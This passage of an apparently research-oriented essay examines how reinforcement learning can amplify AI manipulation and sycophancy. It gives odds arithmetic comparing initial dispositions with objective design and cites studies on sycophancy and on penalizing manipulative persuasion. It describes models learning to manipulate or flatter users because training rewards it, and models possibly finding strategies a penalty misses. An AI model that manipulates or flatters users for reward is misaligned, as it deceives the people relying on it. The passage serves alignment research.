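Good dispositions offer limited protection if training keeps rewarding manipulation. Shaping dispositions before reinforcement learning changes the starting odds of manipulation, while redesigning the objective changes how much training multiplies those odds. Reducing the starting rate from one in a thousand to one in a million divides the odds by about 1,000. An error of 0.05 multiplies them by about 22,000 at β = 0.005 and by about 485 million at β = 0.0025. At β = 0.0025, even a model that started at one in a million manipulates more than 99 per cent of the time.

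The same arithmetic applies when a redesigned objective scores manipulation below honest behaviour. If the gap is 0.05 and β = 0.005, manipulation falls from 90 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. With more optimization, the result depends more on which behaviour scores higher and less on the starting habits, provided training samples both behaviours. This is the main argument for putting more effort into objectives as training grows, and it holds whether the model wants reward or merely has habits.

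The user-feedback experiment, in which safety training offered little protection, fits this argument. Some evidence also suggests that different kinds of training have opposite effects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger scale and training to reason made models more resistant to it. This may be because human raters often reward agreement, whereas an automatic check of a mathematical answer penalizes agreeing with a mistake.

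However, the formula treats a disposition only as a starting rate. It leaves out the possibility that a model's values affect what it explores or how it generalizes, and it applies only to situations that training includes. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Wei and colleagues achieved their best balance of persuasiveness and honesty by using guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a reward penalty for manipulative strategies together. Each measure worked less well alone, and training the models to recognize fabricated claims did not reliably help. The models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find manipulative strategies that the penalty does not cover.
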